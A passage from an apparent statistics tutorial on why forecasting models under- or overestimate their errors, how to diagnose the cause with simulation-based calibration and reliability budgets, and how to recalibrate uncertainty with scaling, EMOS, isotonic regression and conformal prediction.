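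Most forecasting models estimate their noise variance, which would remove the error in this example. The estimate would approach 4, as it did for the neural network described earlier that counted its systematic errors as noise. But a single noise estimate describes only the average error. In another example from McLatchie and colleagues, a coefficient is randomly 2 or −2 in each case, but the model assumes one fixed value. Suppose this coefficient is the effect of a promotion, half of all weeks have one, and the remaining noise has variance 1. The best single estimate of the effect is 0, so in promotion weeks the forecast is 2 units too high or too low, in addition to the noise.

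The expected squared error is 1 in ordinary weeks and 5 in promotion weeks. A model that learns a single noise variance estimates it as the average, 3. The model passes a check over all weeks, but the ratio of realised to predicted squared error is 0.33 in ordinary weeks and 1.67 in promotion weeks. With more data, the model's estimate of the promotion effect narrows around zero, even though every promotion has some effect.

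The learned average also depends on the mix of cases in the training data. If every week next quarter has a promotion, the overall ratio will be 1.67. The ratio can be much higher outside the range of the training data, as it was for the neural networks described earlier.

### Heavy tails

A model that estimates its noise variance from past errors can underestimate it if those errors include too few extreme cases. Suppose the error variance is 4 in 99% of weeks and 400 in the remaining 1%, when a supplier fails. The overall variance is about 8. A training set of 50 weeks has a 61% chance of containing no supplier failure, in which case the estimate will be about 4 and the long-run realised variance will be about twice that. The estimates are correct on average over many training sets, but only because a minority of very high ones offset the many that are too low. A test on 100 held-out weeks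 has a 37% chance of containing no supplier failure either, so the model may well pass.

Even with the right variance, a normal distribution can greatly understate the risk of very large errors. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* compares actual errors with stated uncertainties for physical measurements, uranium levels in soil, national population projections and US energy projections. It describes the probability of large errors with an exponential distribution, which falls much more slowly than a normal one. An error of more than four standard deviations occurs in about one case in 290 under a symmetric exponential distribution, compared with about one in 16,000 under a normal distribution with the same variance.

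Skewed errors cause a similar problem on one side of the interval. Chatfield notes that they are especially common for yearly economic figures that cannot be negative and grow steadily. The large errors are then mostly on the high side, so the upper limit of a symmetric interval can be too low. He also warns that an outlier near the date of the forecast can disproportionately affect both the forecast and its interval.

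### Shocks shared between cases

Many models assume that errors are independent after accounting for the inputs. A heatwave or a strike breaks this assumption by affecting many cases at once. The data then contain less information than the model assumes, so its predicted error is too small.

In the earlier example of 50 shops over 20 weeks, the errors of any two shops in the same week had a correlation of 0.5. Suppose each error has variance 4 and an analyst uses these data to estimate average demand per shop. If the model treats the 1,000 records as independent, it gives the average a variance of 4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.004. The true variance is:

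4 × (1 + 49 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.102

The parameter uncertainty is therefore about 25 times too small. A check on individual shops would hardly detect this, because the noise of 4 is much larger than either figure and the ratio is only 1.02. The effect on a total is much larger, as with the season total discussed earlier. For next week's demand over all 50 shops, the ratio is about 25.

### Change over time

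A model fitted to past data normally assumes that the same process will continue. Chatfield distinguishes slow changes in structure from sudden shifts, such as those in many economic variables after the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War. He cites the forecaster Spyros Makridakis, who concluded that predicting turning points in economic cycles is extremely difficult or impossible.

A sudden shift in the average adds the square of its size to the expected squared error until the model adapts. If the noise variance is 4 and average demand falls by 3 units, the expected squared error rises from 4 to 13, but the predicted variance stays at 4 until the analyst refits the model or the model updates itself.

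With slow change, using a longer history can make things worse. Suppose average demand moves up or down each week by a random amount with variance 0.1, in addition to noise with variance 4. The analyst's model assumes a constant average and forecasts next week from the mean of all past weeks. It also estimates its noise from the variation around that mean:

| Weeks of data | Predicted variance | Expected squared error | Ratio |
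|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 10.7 | 17.4 | 1.6 |

The model treats some of the past change in demand as noise, which raises its predicted variance. The squared error rises faster because next week comes at the end of the series, when demand has had the most time to move away from its historical average. With a very long history, the ratio of squared error to predicted variance approaches 2. The gap is wider for forecasts further ahead, because demand continues to move after the last observation.

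### The effect of more data

Collecting more data of the same kind helps with only some of these causes:

| Cause | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|
| Parameters treated as known | Shrinks as p/n falls |
| Selection from a fixed list of models | Usually shrinks, because spurious effects become smaller |
| Mean-field approximation | Shrinks if the number of parameters stays fixed |
| Rare, very large errors | Shrinks once the data contain enough of them |
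| Noise variance fixed too low | Remains |
| Errors that differ between kinds of cases | Remain if the model learns only one noise variance |
| Inputs that the analyst has to forecast | Remains |
| Shared shocks treated as independent | Remains for totals |
| Change over time | Remains, and can grow with a longer history |

Even the causes that should shrink with more data may not shrink in practice, because analysts who have more data often fit larger models and compare more of them. The ratio p/n may then stay the same while the effect of selection grows. In Chatfield's experience, more complicated ARIMA models and neural networks often fitted past data better without forecasting better.

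### When models overestimate their errors

Many of these mechanisms can also make predicted errors too large. A noise variance fixed at 9 when the true value is 4 gives a ratio of about 0.44. Predicted errors are also too large when a model learns its noise from an unusually disrupted period. If 10% of the training weeks had an error variance of 40 and the rest 4, the estimate would be about 7.6, and the ratio would be 0.53 if the disruption never returned. Wang and Blei point out that when a model is misspecified, even intervals from the exact posterior can cover far too much or far too little.

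A prior can have this effect when there are few data. For the newly opened shop in the earlier example, the expected squared error was 7, of which 3 came from differences between shops. If the analyst's prior assumes 12 for that part instead of 3, the model predicts a variance of 16. As sales data accumulate, the prior has less influence and the ratio moves towards 1.

Mean-field approximations can overestimate errors even with plenty of data. Odgers and colleagues construct a case with very many parameters in which, for inputs like those in the training data, the approximation's parameter uncertainty is no lower after training than before.

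A wrong formula can also make intervals too wide. Some textbooks and programs multiply the one-step error variance by the horizon h, which Chatfield says is correct only for a random walk, a series that changes by an independent random amount at each step. For exponential smoothing, which updates its estimate by a fraction α of each new error, the correct multiplier is 1 + (h − 1)α². With α = 0.3 and a horizon of 13 weeks, this multiplier is 2.08, so multiplying by 13 instead makes the predicted variance more than six times the correct value.

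## Finding which cause is at work

In busy weeks, the demand model's squared errors were 1.9 times the predicted variance. Many different causes could produce that figure, and so could a mistake in the calculation. The analyst can narrow them down with four checks:

1. Run simulated outcomes through the evaluation code to find mistakes in the calculation.
2. Simulate whole datasets from the model and refit it to each one to find faults in the model code or the sampler.
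3. Split the real errors into bias and spread.
4. See how the remaining mismatch varies with horizon, date and kind of case.

The order matters because the later results are ambiguous without the earlier ones. When real data look unlike the model's simulations, the posterior may be inaccurate or the model may be unable to generate such data. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this comparison alone does not distinguish between these causes.

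### Mistakes in the calculation

Simple mistakes can produce large ratios. Dividing the busy-week MSE of 11.4 by the predicted standard deviation, 2.45, instead of the variance gives 4.7. Leaving the noise out of the predicted variance gives 11.4 ÷ 3.5 = 3.3. A model fitted to the logarithm of demand would predict a variance of about 0.04 for the same week, and dividing by that gives about 280. The analyst should convert such a model's simulated outcomes back to units of demand before calculating the variance. For a random walk, dividing four-week squared errors by one-week variances gives a ratio of about 4.

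To test the code, the analyst can replace the real held-out outcomes with outcomes simulated from the model's own predictive distributions. Over many simulated sets, the ratio should average 1. If the code left out the noise in busy weeks, the ratio would average 6 ÷ 3.5 = 1.7. This test needs no refitting, but it can't reveal mistakes in the real outcomes, such as sales recorded in boxes instead of units, so the analyst should also check a few weeks by hand.

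### Simulating data and refitting the model

The next check uses data generated to satisfy the model's assumptions. If the predicted and realised errors still disagree, the fault is in the code or the sampler.

One simulated dataset is not enough to show whether code computes a posterior correctly. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example, adapted here. An unknown mean has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and is measured once with noise variance 1. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the measurement is 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the truth is 1.5 standard deviations away. Faulty code that set both variances to 10 would give the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24. The truth would then be only 0.5 standard deviations away, so the faulty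 code would look better than the correct code.

Simulation-based calibration avoids this by repeating the exercise with many true values. For the demand model, it works as follows:

1. Draw a set of parameter values from the prior. Suppose the promotion effect in this set is 4 units.
2. Simulate a demand history from these values, along with some held-out weeks.
3. Fit the model to the simulated history and keep 99 posterior draws, spaced far enough apart in the sampler's output to be nearly independent.
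4. Count the draws with a promotion effect below 4. This count is the rank of the true value, from 0 to 99.
5. Forecast the simulated held-out weeks and calculate their squared z-scores.
6. Repeat with new parameter values, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

The true value and the posterior draws come from the same distribution given the simulated data, so every rank should be equally likely. The squared z-scores, which are an addition to the standard procedure, should average 1. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per bar of the histogram, so 20 bars require 400 fits. The fits can run in parallel, and even a few can reveal gross faults.

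The shapes mean the same as in a PIT histogram, so a U shape indicates posteriors that are too narrow. Spikes at the ends suggest that successive draws are too similar, and should disappear if the analyst spaces the draws further apart.

If the sampler produced a normal posterior with half the correct standard deviation, about 52% of ranks would fall in the lowest and highest tenths, instead of 20%. In a busy week where parameter uncertainty should contribute 3.5 to the variance and noise 2.5, the predicted variance would be 3.4 instead of 6, so the ratio of correct to predicted variance would be 1.8. In a week with little parameter uncertainty, the same fault would barely change the ratio. The z-scores are therefore needed to measure how much a fault detected from the ranks affects the forecasts.

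### Locating a fault in the code or the sampler

Modrák, Moon and colleagues explain in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) that a failed check means the simulator, the model code and the sampler do not all agree, but does not show which is wrong. Changing one of them at a time can help. Talts and colleagues fitted the same regression with Stan's main sampler and with its variational approximation. The first gave a flat histogram, while the second badly underestimated the slope, so the approximation was at fault. In another test, they simulated a coefficient from a prior with standard deviation 10 but fitted a model whose prior had standard deviation 1. This produced a U-shaped histogram even though the sampler was accurate.

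Modrák and colleagues used the same sampler to compare three ways of coding one component of a model. One version failed because an exponent in a formula was off by one. They note that its results were only slightly biased, so an informal check would probably have missed the error.

Checking only the individual parameters can miss serious faults. For example, a program can pass by ignoring the data and returning the prior, because the true values came from the prior too. Modrák and colleagues therefore also rank the likelihood, which is the probability density of the simulated data under each set of parameter values. In their experiment, this exposed a program that ignored all the data after a handful of simulations. When the program ignored one of three observations, they needed about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of 20 observations, the likelihood of the full data showed only a small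 discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations.

The likelihood also revealed missing correlations between parameters, which the separate parameter ranks did not. Modrák and colleagues suggest adding the predictions that matter to the user, which for a planner might include total demand for a season. In *Discriminative Calibration*, Yao and Domke (2023) instead train a classifier to find differences between the true values and the posterior draws. This is usually more sensitive than the rank test and also measures the size of the fault.

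### When only the real data fail

If a model passes simulation-based calibration but fails the check against real data, its assumptions are the most likely cause. Simulation-based calibration can't test those assumptions because it never uses real outcomes.

Neural networks that learn to produce posteriors from simulated data are an exception. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) compared such a network with a standard sampler on a model of reaction times. The two agreed when the model was right, but disagreed considerably when the data included occasional slow responses from people whose minds had wandered. So when the model doesn't fit the real data, the network's computation can fail too. Running a slower, trusted sampler on the same data can reveal this.

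*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for use when held-out data are hard to obtain. It compares the ordinary posterior with one fitted to give good predictions, and the two should converge if the model is right. In a seismic imaging study, comparing them visually distinguished a correct model from one with the wrong sensor locations.

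### Separating bias from spread

The MSE is the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors around that mean. Suppose the mean error in the demand model's busy weeks is 1.5, another invented figure. Bias then accounts for 1.5² = 2.25 of the 5.4 by which the MSE exceeds the predicted variance. The remaining error variance is 11.4 − 2.25 = 9.15, still about 1.5 times the predicted variance.

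Both parts are probably real. If the errors are independent, the mean error of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.43, so it is 3.5 standard errors above zero. If the errors are also normal, the 95% interval for the remaining ratio is about 1.1 to 2.4.

Weather forecasters use a more general version called the Reliability Budget. Rodwell, Lang and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability in ensemble data assimilation*, introduced it, and Rodwell (2016), in *Using ensemble data assimilation to diagnose flow-dependent forecast reliability*, writes it in this form:

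mean squared departure from observations = bias² + ensemble variance + observation uncertainty + residual

The ensemble variance includes the correction for the number of members. A positive residual suggests too little spread, and a negative one too much. For busy weeks, with no measurement error, the budget is:

11.4 = 2.25 + 6 + 0 + 3.15

With n forecasts, the analyst should multiply the squared departure and the squared bias by n/(n − 1), because the analyst estimates the bias from the same forecasts' average error. With 50 weeks, this raises the residual to about 3.3.

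Rodwell and Wernli (2023), in *Uncertainty growth and forecast reliability during extratropical cyclogenesis*, applied the budget to ECMWF's two-day forecasts of the height of a pressure surface. They used the uncertainty in the estimated true state in place of observation uncertainty. Near the east coast of North America, the result in square metres was roughly:

15² = 6² + 18² + 3² − 12²

The typical error was 15 metres and the spread was 18. If bias and uncertainty in the true state were ignored, a spread of 15 would have seemed right. After subtracting both, Rodwell and Wernli found that the spread should have been about 13.4.

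#### Bias that varies

The budget subtracts only the average bias, so a bias that changes from case to case remains in the residual. Suppose half the busy weeks have promotions, with a mean error of 3.3, and half have holidays, with a mean error of −0.3. The average is still 1.5, but each group's mean differs from it by 1.8. This adds 1.8² = 3.24 to the error variance, enough to explain the whole residual. The model's spread would then be right, but its estimates of the promotion and holiday effects would be wrong.

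The bias can also depend on the size of the forecast. Dirkson and Buehner examine an ensemble that overstates every departure from normal conditions by a factor of two. Its variance is 0.4 and its MSE is 1.0, so it appears to need more spread. Halving each member's departure from normal reduces both the variance and the MSE to 0.1. Adding random noise to the members instead would also make the variance match the MSE, but would leave the MSE at 1.0. A plot of errors against forecasts would show the fault, because outcomes would tend to fall below high forecasts and above low ones.

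#### Bias that the model already allows for

The predicted variance may already account for some bias. If all busy weeks share the four posterior draws used earlier, the parameter uncertainty of 3.5 represents an error common to all of them, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. A mean error of 1.5 would then not be unusual. But the variance of the errors around their mean should then equal the noise variance of 2.5, and it is 9.15, or 3.7 times as much. The most likely causes would then be underestimated noise or a bias that varies between weeks.

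### Reading the pattern

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio is wrong on simulated outcomes without refitting | Mistake in the calculation | Check units, scale, noise and horizon |
| Ratio or ranks are wrong after simulating and refitting | Model code or sampler | Change one of them at a time |
| Mean error is not zero | Wrong or missing effect | Compare mean errors by kind of case |
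| Ratio is similar everywhere | Noise variance too small | Look at the median squared z-score |
| Ratio grows with horizon | Uncertain trend, or inputs that need forecasting | Rerun with the measured inputs |
| Ratio jumps at a date | Change in the process or in how it is recorded | Compare mean errors before and after |
| A few z-scores are huge | Heavy tails, data mistakes or tiny predicted variances | Inspect those cases |
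| Errors move together | Shared shocks or shared parameter errors | Calculate the ratio for totals |
| Match is good on training data only | Overfitting, model selection or change over time | Hold out random weeks from the training period |

The median squared z-score shows whether a high ZMS comes from predicted variances that are generally too small or from a few extreme errors. For a correct model with normal errors, this median is about 0.45. If every predicted variance were too small by a factor of 1.5, the median would rise to about 0.68. If instead two z-scores of 5 had raised the ZMS to 1.5 over 100 weeks, the median would hardly change.

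Rerunning old forecasts with measured inputs isolates the effect of the inputs, although it is not a fair test of accuracy. If the ratio no longer grows when the measured temperature replaces the temperature forecast, the temperature forecast was the cause. If the ratio still grows, the trend is a more likely cause.

When the ratio jumps on a particular date, the mean error can show what changed. A lasting change in average demand moves the mean error away from zero until the model adapts, whereas more noise makes errors larger in both directions.

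If the model is right, the errors of its one-week-ahead forecasts should not be correlated from one week to the next. With 100 forecasts, a correlation above about 0.2 suggests that the model adapts too slowly or omits something that persists. A shock can also affect many shops in one week but not the next, so the analyst should calculate correlations between shops too.

A model that fits its training data but fails on later data may have overfitted, or the process it forecasts may have changed. Refitting the model without a random set of weeks from the training period can help distinguish the two. If the refitted model does well on those weeks but poorly on later ones, it is more likely that the process has changed.

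*Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) describes another sign of overfitting, which is that the real training data have a higher likelihood than most datasets simulated from the fitted model. Posterior predictive checks use the same data to fit and test the model, so they usually reject a correct model less often than their stated rate, and passing one is weak evidence that the model is right.

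### Several causes and false leads

The same pattern can have several causes. Rodwell studied 54 forecasts that started in conditions likely to produce large thunderstorm systems over North America. Five days ahead, the ensemble seemed to have too little spread near western Europe, but the difference was not statistically significant. By then, errors from different sources had also spread and interacted, so their causes were hard to identify. Twelve hours ahead, the residual near the storms was about twice the ensemble variance.

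Even then, Rodwell had more than one possible explanation. The random variation that the ensemble adds for small-scale processes might have been too weak, or the model might have released heat too low in the atmosphere. He considered observation error unlikely because aircraft wind measurements in that area are accurate and plentiful.

Changing one component at a time can give stronger evidence. In related work that Rodwell cites, turning off the added random variation worsened the spread shortfall in stormy regions but reduced the excess spread in calm, high-pressure ones.

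The analyst can also simulate a suspected fault. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) describes generating data from one model and fitting another to see how the mismatch affects the rank histogram. For the demand model, the analyst could simulate promotions whose effects vary, then fit the existing model, which assumes a fixed effect. If the simulated ratios aren't close to the real ones of 1.1 in calm weeks and 1.9 in busy weeks, varying promotion effects are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

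Dividing a small test set into many groups often produces false leads. Suppose an analyst splits 100 weeks into ten groups of ten. For a correct model with independent normal errors, the ZMS in each group has a 95% range of 0.32 to 2.05, and the chance that at least one group falls outside that range is about 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, a high ZMS would have to exceed about 2.7 to count as significant. Trying several ways of grouping the weeks further raises the risk of a false lead.

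Small samples can produce combinations of results that no real system could have. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) derives a formula linking several measures of ensemble reliability and uses it to identify estimates that could arise only through sampling error. An analyst who finds a suspicious group should therefore test the suspected cause on weeks that were not used to find the group.

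## Correcting the error estimate with past errors

An analyst who cannot find or remove the cause of a mismatch can still use the model's past errors to correct its stated uncertainty without refitting the model. Statisticians call this recalibration.

### One scaling factor

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted variance by the same number, c. If the errors are normal, the log score shows which number is best. Multiplying the variances by c divides each squared z-score by c and adds ln c to the logarithm of each variance, so the average score becomes:

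½ × (ZMS ÷ c + ln c + average of ln v + ln 2π)

Its derivative with respect to c is ½ × (1/c − ZMS/c²), which is zero when c equals the ZMS. The best multiplier of the variance is therefore the ZMS, and the best multiplier of the standard deviation is √ZMS.

The demand model has a ZMS of 1.5, so its predicted variances rise from 2 and 6 to 3 and 9:

| Weeks | Corrected variance | Realised MSE | MSE ÷ corrected variance | Coverage of 95% intervals |
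|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3 | 2.2 | 0.73 | 97.8% |
| Busy | 9 | 11.4 | 1.27 | 91.8% |

The ZMS is now 1, and the average log score has improved from 2.29 to 2.24. But the intervals have become too wide in calm weeks and are still too narrow in busy ones. A planner who stocks to the upper limit would run out in about one busy week in 25, down from one in 13 but still more often than the intended one in 40.

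To correct posterior samples, the analyst multiplies each simulated outcome's distance from the forecast by √1.5, or about 1.22. Applying the same factor to every week of a simulated season keeps the correlations between weeks, so the variance of the season's total also rises by a factor of 1.5.

Levi and colleagues used a scaling factor in 2019 to correct neural networks' noise estimates. In *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021), Laves, Ihler and colleagues applied one to the whole predicted variance, including the parameter uncertainty estimated with dropout. They trained three types of network on each of four tasks, such as estimating a child's age from a hand scan. All 12 networks underestimated their errors. The predicted standard deviations had to be multiplied by 1.26 to 3.98, so the variances were too small by factors of 1.6 to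 16.

One network's 90% intervals for age contained only about half of the true values. After scaling, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of outcomes in every case, but some intervals at lower levels became too wide. A single scaling factor cannot correct both the 99% intervals and the lower-level ones if the errors are not normal.

Scaling also did little to help the networks detect unfamiliar inputs. When Laves and colleagues gave networks trained on images of hands images of breast tissue instead, the corrected uncertainty rose only slightly.

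### Relating predicted to realised variance

A single factor assumes that the model is wrong by the same proportion everywhere. The analyst can instead fit a relation between predicted and realised variance. In the demand example, the straight line through the two groups is:

corrected variance = −2.4 + 2.3v

This gives the right values of 2.2 and 11.4 for the two kinds of week, but it turns negative when v is below about 1.04. A power law through the same two points stays positive:

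corrected variance = 0.78 × v^1.5

The two curves also differ for large variances. For a week with a predicted variance of 12, the line gives about 25 and the power law about 32. The data cannot show which is right, because any two-parameter curve of this kind can pass through two points.

There is only weak evidence that a curve is needed. Assuming normal errors, the exponent of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.26, and an exponent of 1 would reduce the power law to the single factor. The Akaike information criterion slightly favours the power law, but a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level just fails to reject the single factor.

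Weather forecasters use similar regressions to correct ensembles. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed a method known as EMOS or nonhomogeneous regression. It corrects the forecast and the variance together:

corrected mean = a + b × ensemble mean

corrected variance = c + d × ensemble variance

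The analyst estimates the coefficients from past forecasts and outcomes. *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* (2014) requires c and d to be non-negative, which rules out an intercept of −2.4. If the demand forecasts stay fixed, the best permitted fit under the log score is c = 0 and d = 1.5, which is the single factor again. The restriction keeps the variance positive but prevents the correction from growing faster than the predicted variance.

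Other versions use a different scale. *Calibration of medium-range metocean forecasts for the North Sea* (2025) relates the standard deviation of the errors to the ensemble's standard deviation with a straight line. *D-Vine GAM Copula based Quantile Regression with Application to Ensemble Postprocessing* (2023) relates their logarithms, which produces a power law. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) reports that the straight-line version with a normal distribution is still the most popular choice for temperature.

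A few large errors can dominate a regression that predicts squared errors, so *Spread Calibration of Ensemble MOS Forecasts* (Veenhuis) regresses the square root of the absolute error on the square root of the ensemble's standard deviation. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the square root of the absolute error averages 0.82 × √σ, so the analyst can divide the predicted value by 0.82 and square the result to get a standard deviation.

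Veenhuis fits a separate line for each weather station. If the line's slope is negative or too uncertain, he discards the line and uses a standard error that does not depend on the spread. In tests on temperature forecasts from a 42-member North American ensemble, this method was more reliable than an earlier one that applied the same adjustment factor to every station.

ECMWF found that EMOS made its six-day temperature forecasts for European stations about as good as uncorrected four-day forecasts. Gaining that much by improving the forecasting system itself typically takes two decades. Some of the benefit came from correcting bias, so the result does not show how much came from the better variance.

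### Isotonic recalibration

Isotonic regression requires only that the corrected variance never fall as the predicted variance rises, so the user doesn't have to choose the shape of the curve. Suppose forecasts with predicted variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have mean squared errors of 1.5, 4, 3 and 7, with equal numbers in each group. The third error is lower than the second, so the method merges those two groups and gives both the average, 3.5. The corrected variances are then 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 7.

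The data provide no basis for extending the curve beyond their range. In the demand example, the curve would give 2.2 and 11.4 for the two observed levels. Most software extends it as a flat line, so a week with a predicted variance of 12 would also get 11.4, which is less than the overconfident model predicted.

Pernot (2023), in *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, tested this method on the QM9 molecules. Before correction, the ZMS was about 0.32, so the predicted variances were roughly three times too large. He fitted the correction to 10,000 molecules and tested it on 13,885 others. When he grouped the test molecules by predicted uncertainty, isotonic regression reduced the error in a typical group's ZMS from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.2. Chance alone would produce about 1.1. When he grouped them by molecular mass, the factor after correction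 was still 1.3.

He also tried a separate scaling factor for each of several bins of predicted uncertainty. With 20 to 40 bins, this matched isotonic regression or slightly improved on it for groups with similar predicted uncertainty. It took at least 50 bins to do as well for groups defined by the molecules' properties, and no number of bins worked well for both. With one bin per molecule, each corrected standard deviation would equal that molecule's error, so the fit would be perfect but useless for new molecules.

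#### Relabelling quantiles

Isotonic regression can correct probabilities instead of variances. If 95% of past outcomes fell below the model's 99% quantiles, the analyst relabels these as 95% quantiles. In the demand example, if errors are normal within each type of week, the model's 99.2% quantile would become the new 97.5% quantile. This is hard to estimate from 100 weeks, because only two or three outcomes should exceed the 97.5% quantile.

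The November 2026 study *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that such relabelling can remove the pooled calibration error completely if the overall share of outcomes below the model's quantiles changes continuously with the quantile level. But the same relabelling applies at every horizon. In the earlier example, 4% of outcomes fell below the 10% quantile at one horizon and 16% at another. Raising the quantile keeps the second share at 16% or more, and lowering it keeps the first at 4% or less. One horizon is therefore always off by at least 6 percentage points, so the average error across the two is at least 3 points.

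The study then tested relabelling on 14 pretrained models and 42 dataset configurations. It fitted the correction to the earliest 20% of forecast windows and evaluated it on the later ones. The average error by horizon improved in 62% of the model and dataset pairs.

On average, isotonic recalibration reduced the pooled error by 37%, the per-horizon error by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%. The least calibrated models benefited most. Recalibration reduced the pooled error of Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM by between 51% and 62%, but hardly changed Moirai-Large's per-horizon error.

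The correction could work very well where a model was overconfident throughout. On daily traffic speeds in Seattle, Chronos-2's 90% intervals contained 77% of later outcomes before recalibration and 91% after. The correction did little when the error depended on the size of the forecast. In five-minute traffic data, 29% of speeds exceeded Chronos-T5-Small's 90% quantile when it predicted congestion, and a single relabelling left most of that pattern in place. The study tested three other recalibration methods, with similar results.

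### Intervals from past forecast errors

An analyst who only needs an interval can build it directly from past errors, as Williams and Goodman did for telephone lines. *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) explains how to do this and when it works. The analyst runs a rolling-origin test, always fitting the model to the same number of past weeks, and records the errors at the chosen horizon. The analyst then adds the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these errors to a new forecast to get the ends of a 95% interval.

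The recorded errors include the effects of noise, uncertain parameters and a misspecified model. If the forecasts have been too low, most of the errors are positive and an interval built from them moves up. Lee and Scholtes prove that average coverage approaches the stated level as data accumulate, even when the forecasts come from a misspecified model or an expert's judgement. The main condition is that the process is stationary, meaning that its behaviour does not change over time. In their tests of forecasts up to ten steps ahead, the intervals were fairly robust with more than 120 observations.

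An interval with correct average coverage can still be too wide for a calm week and too narrow for a busy one. If the errors within each type of week are normal and centred on zero, the 95% interval from all 100 demand errors would extend about 5.6 units either side of the forecast. It would cover almost every calm week but only 90% of busy ones, so nearly all the misses would occur in busy weeks.

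Using quantiles of z-scores keeps the model's distinction between calm and busy weeks. The interval then extends about 2.42 predicted standard deviations either side of the forecast, and contains the outcome in 98% of calm weeks and 92% of busy ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses past errors, but guarantees coverage for a finite sample. The analyst ranks held-out cases by a score, such as the absolute z-score. For a 95% interval from n cases, the limit is the k-th smallest score, where k is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 100 past weeks, 0.95 × 101 = 95.95, so k is 96. If the 96th smallest score is 2.4, the interval for next week extends 2.4 predicted standard deviations on either side of the forecast.

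The proof assumes that the 100 past scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that changing their order would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 101 possible ranks. The probability that it is no larger than the 96th smallest past score is therefore at least 96 ÷ 101, or 95.05%. This holds even if the errors are not normally distributed and the model is badly wrong, though a poor model will usually have wide intervals.

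The 95% is an average over possible sets of past weeks and over new weeks. If one set of 100 past weeks contains unusually small errors, the intervals will be too narrow for as long as the analyst uses that set. If the scores are independent and continuous, long-run coverage will be between about 90% and 98% for 95% of sets of 100 weeks.

The guarantee doesn't hold separately for each kind of week either. Using the z-scores from all weeks would still give about 92% coverage in busy weeks. The analyst can get a guarantee for busy weeks by using only the 50 scores from those weeks, as long as they are exchangeable with the scores of future busy weeks. But higher coverage levels require more scores, and with fewer than 99, the method returns an infinitely wide 99% interval.

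Conformal prediction does not estimate the squared error. It controls how often outcomes fall outside the interval but not how far outside they fall.

### Series that change

Time series often violate exchangeability, because demand grows, habits change and errors close together in time are similar. If the standard deviation of normally distributed errors grew by 25% after the analyst set a correct 95% interval, coverage would fall to about 88%.

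In the November 2026 study, isotonic recalibration reduced the pooled error by 37% when fitted to the earliest windows and by 67% when fitted to randomly chosen ones. The random windows included information about the later period that would not be available in real use.

One solution is to give recent errors more weight. Each week, the analyst could set the scaling factor to 0.95 times its previous value plus 0.05 times the latest squared z-score. The factor is then about as precise as an equally weighted average of 39 weeks, with a standard error of 0.23 if the errors are normal and the true ZMS is 1. A larger weight on the latest week would make the factor respond faster to changes but also make it noisier.

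Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the miss rate used to calculate the interval:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the rate adjusts. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the rate by 1.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate by 0.1 points. Nineteen hits offset one miss, so the rate stays stable only if about one outcome in 20 is a miss.

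If the rate falls to zero, the method issues an infinitely wide interval, which cannot miss. If it reaches 1, the method issues an empty one, which must miss. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the realised miss rate over T forecasts differs from the target by no more than:

(0.95 + γ) ÷ (γT)

This guarantee holds no matter how the series changes, but with γ = 0.02 the limit is 49 percentage points after 100 weeks and takes nearly 5,000 weeks to fall to 1 point. Actual miss rates are usually much closer to the target than this worst case. The guarantee doesn't cover when the misses occur, so they could all come in the busiest weeks.

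| Method | Guarantee | Main condition | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single factor | ZMS approaches 1 with more data | Errors keep the same distribution | Correct variance for each kind of week |
| Variance regression | Correct average squared error at each predicted variance, with enough data | The fitted relation is right and stays the same | Correct variance for holidays and promotions separately |
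| Isotonic relabelling | Correct pooled coverage with enough data | Past and new cases are alike | Correct coverage at each horizon |
| Past-error intervals | Correct average coverage with enough data | The process is stationary | Correct coverage in the conditions of a given week |
| Conformal prediction | At least the stated average coverage in any sample size | Past and new scores are exchangeable | Correct coverage for each kind of week |
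| Adaptive conformal inference | Correct coverage in the long run | None on the data | Correct coverage over any short period |

### Testing the correction

The analyst must test the correction on outcomes that were not used to choose it. If there are few outcomes, the analyst can imitate real use by calculating each week's factor from earlier weeks only and then testing the resulting z-scores.

An estimated factor leaves the model slightly overconfident on average. If the factor is estimated from n normally distributed errors, the expected ZMS on new cases is n ÷ (n − 2), which is 1.02 for 100 errors and 1.25 for 10.

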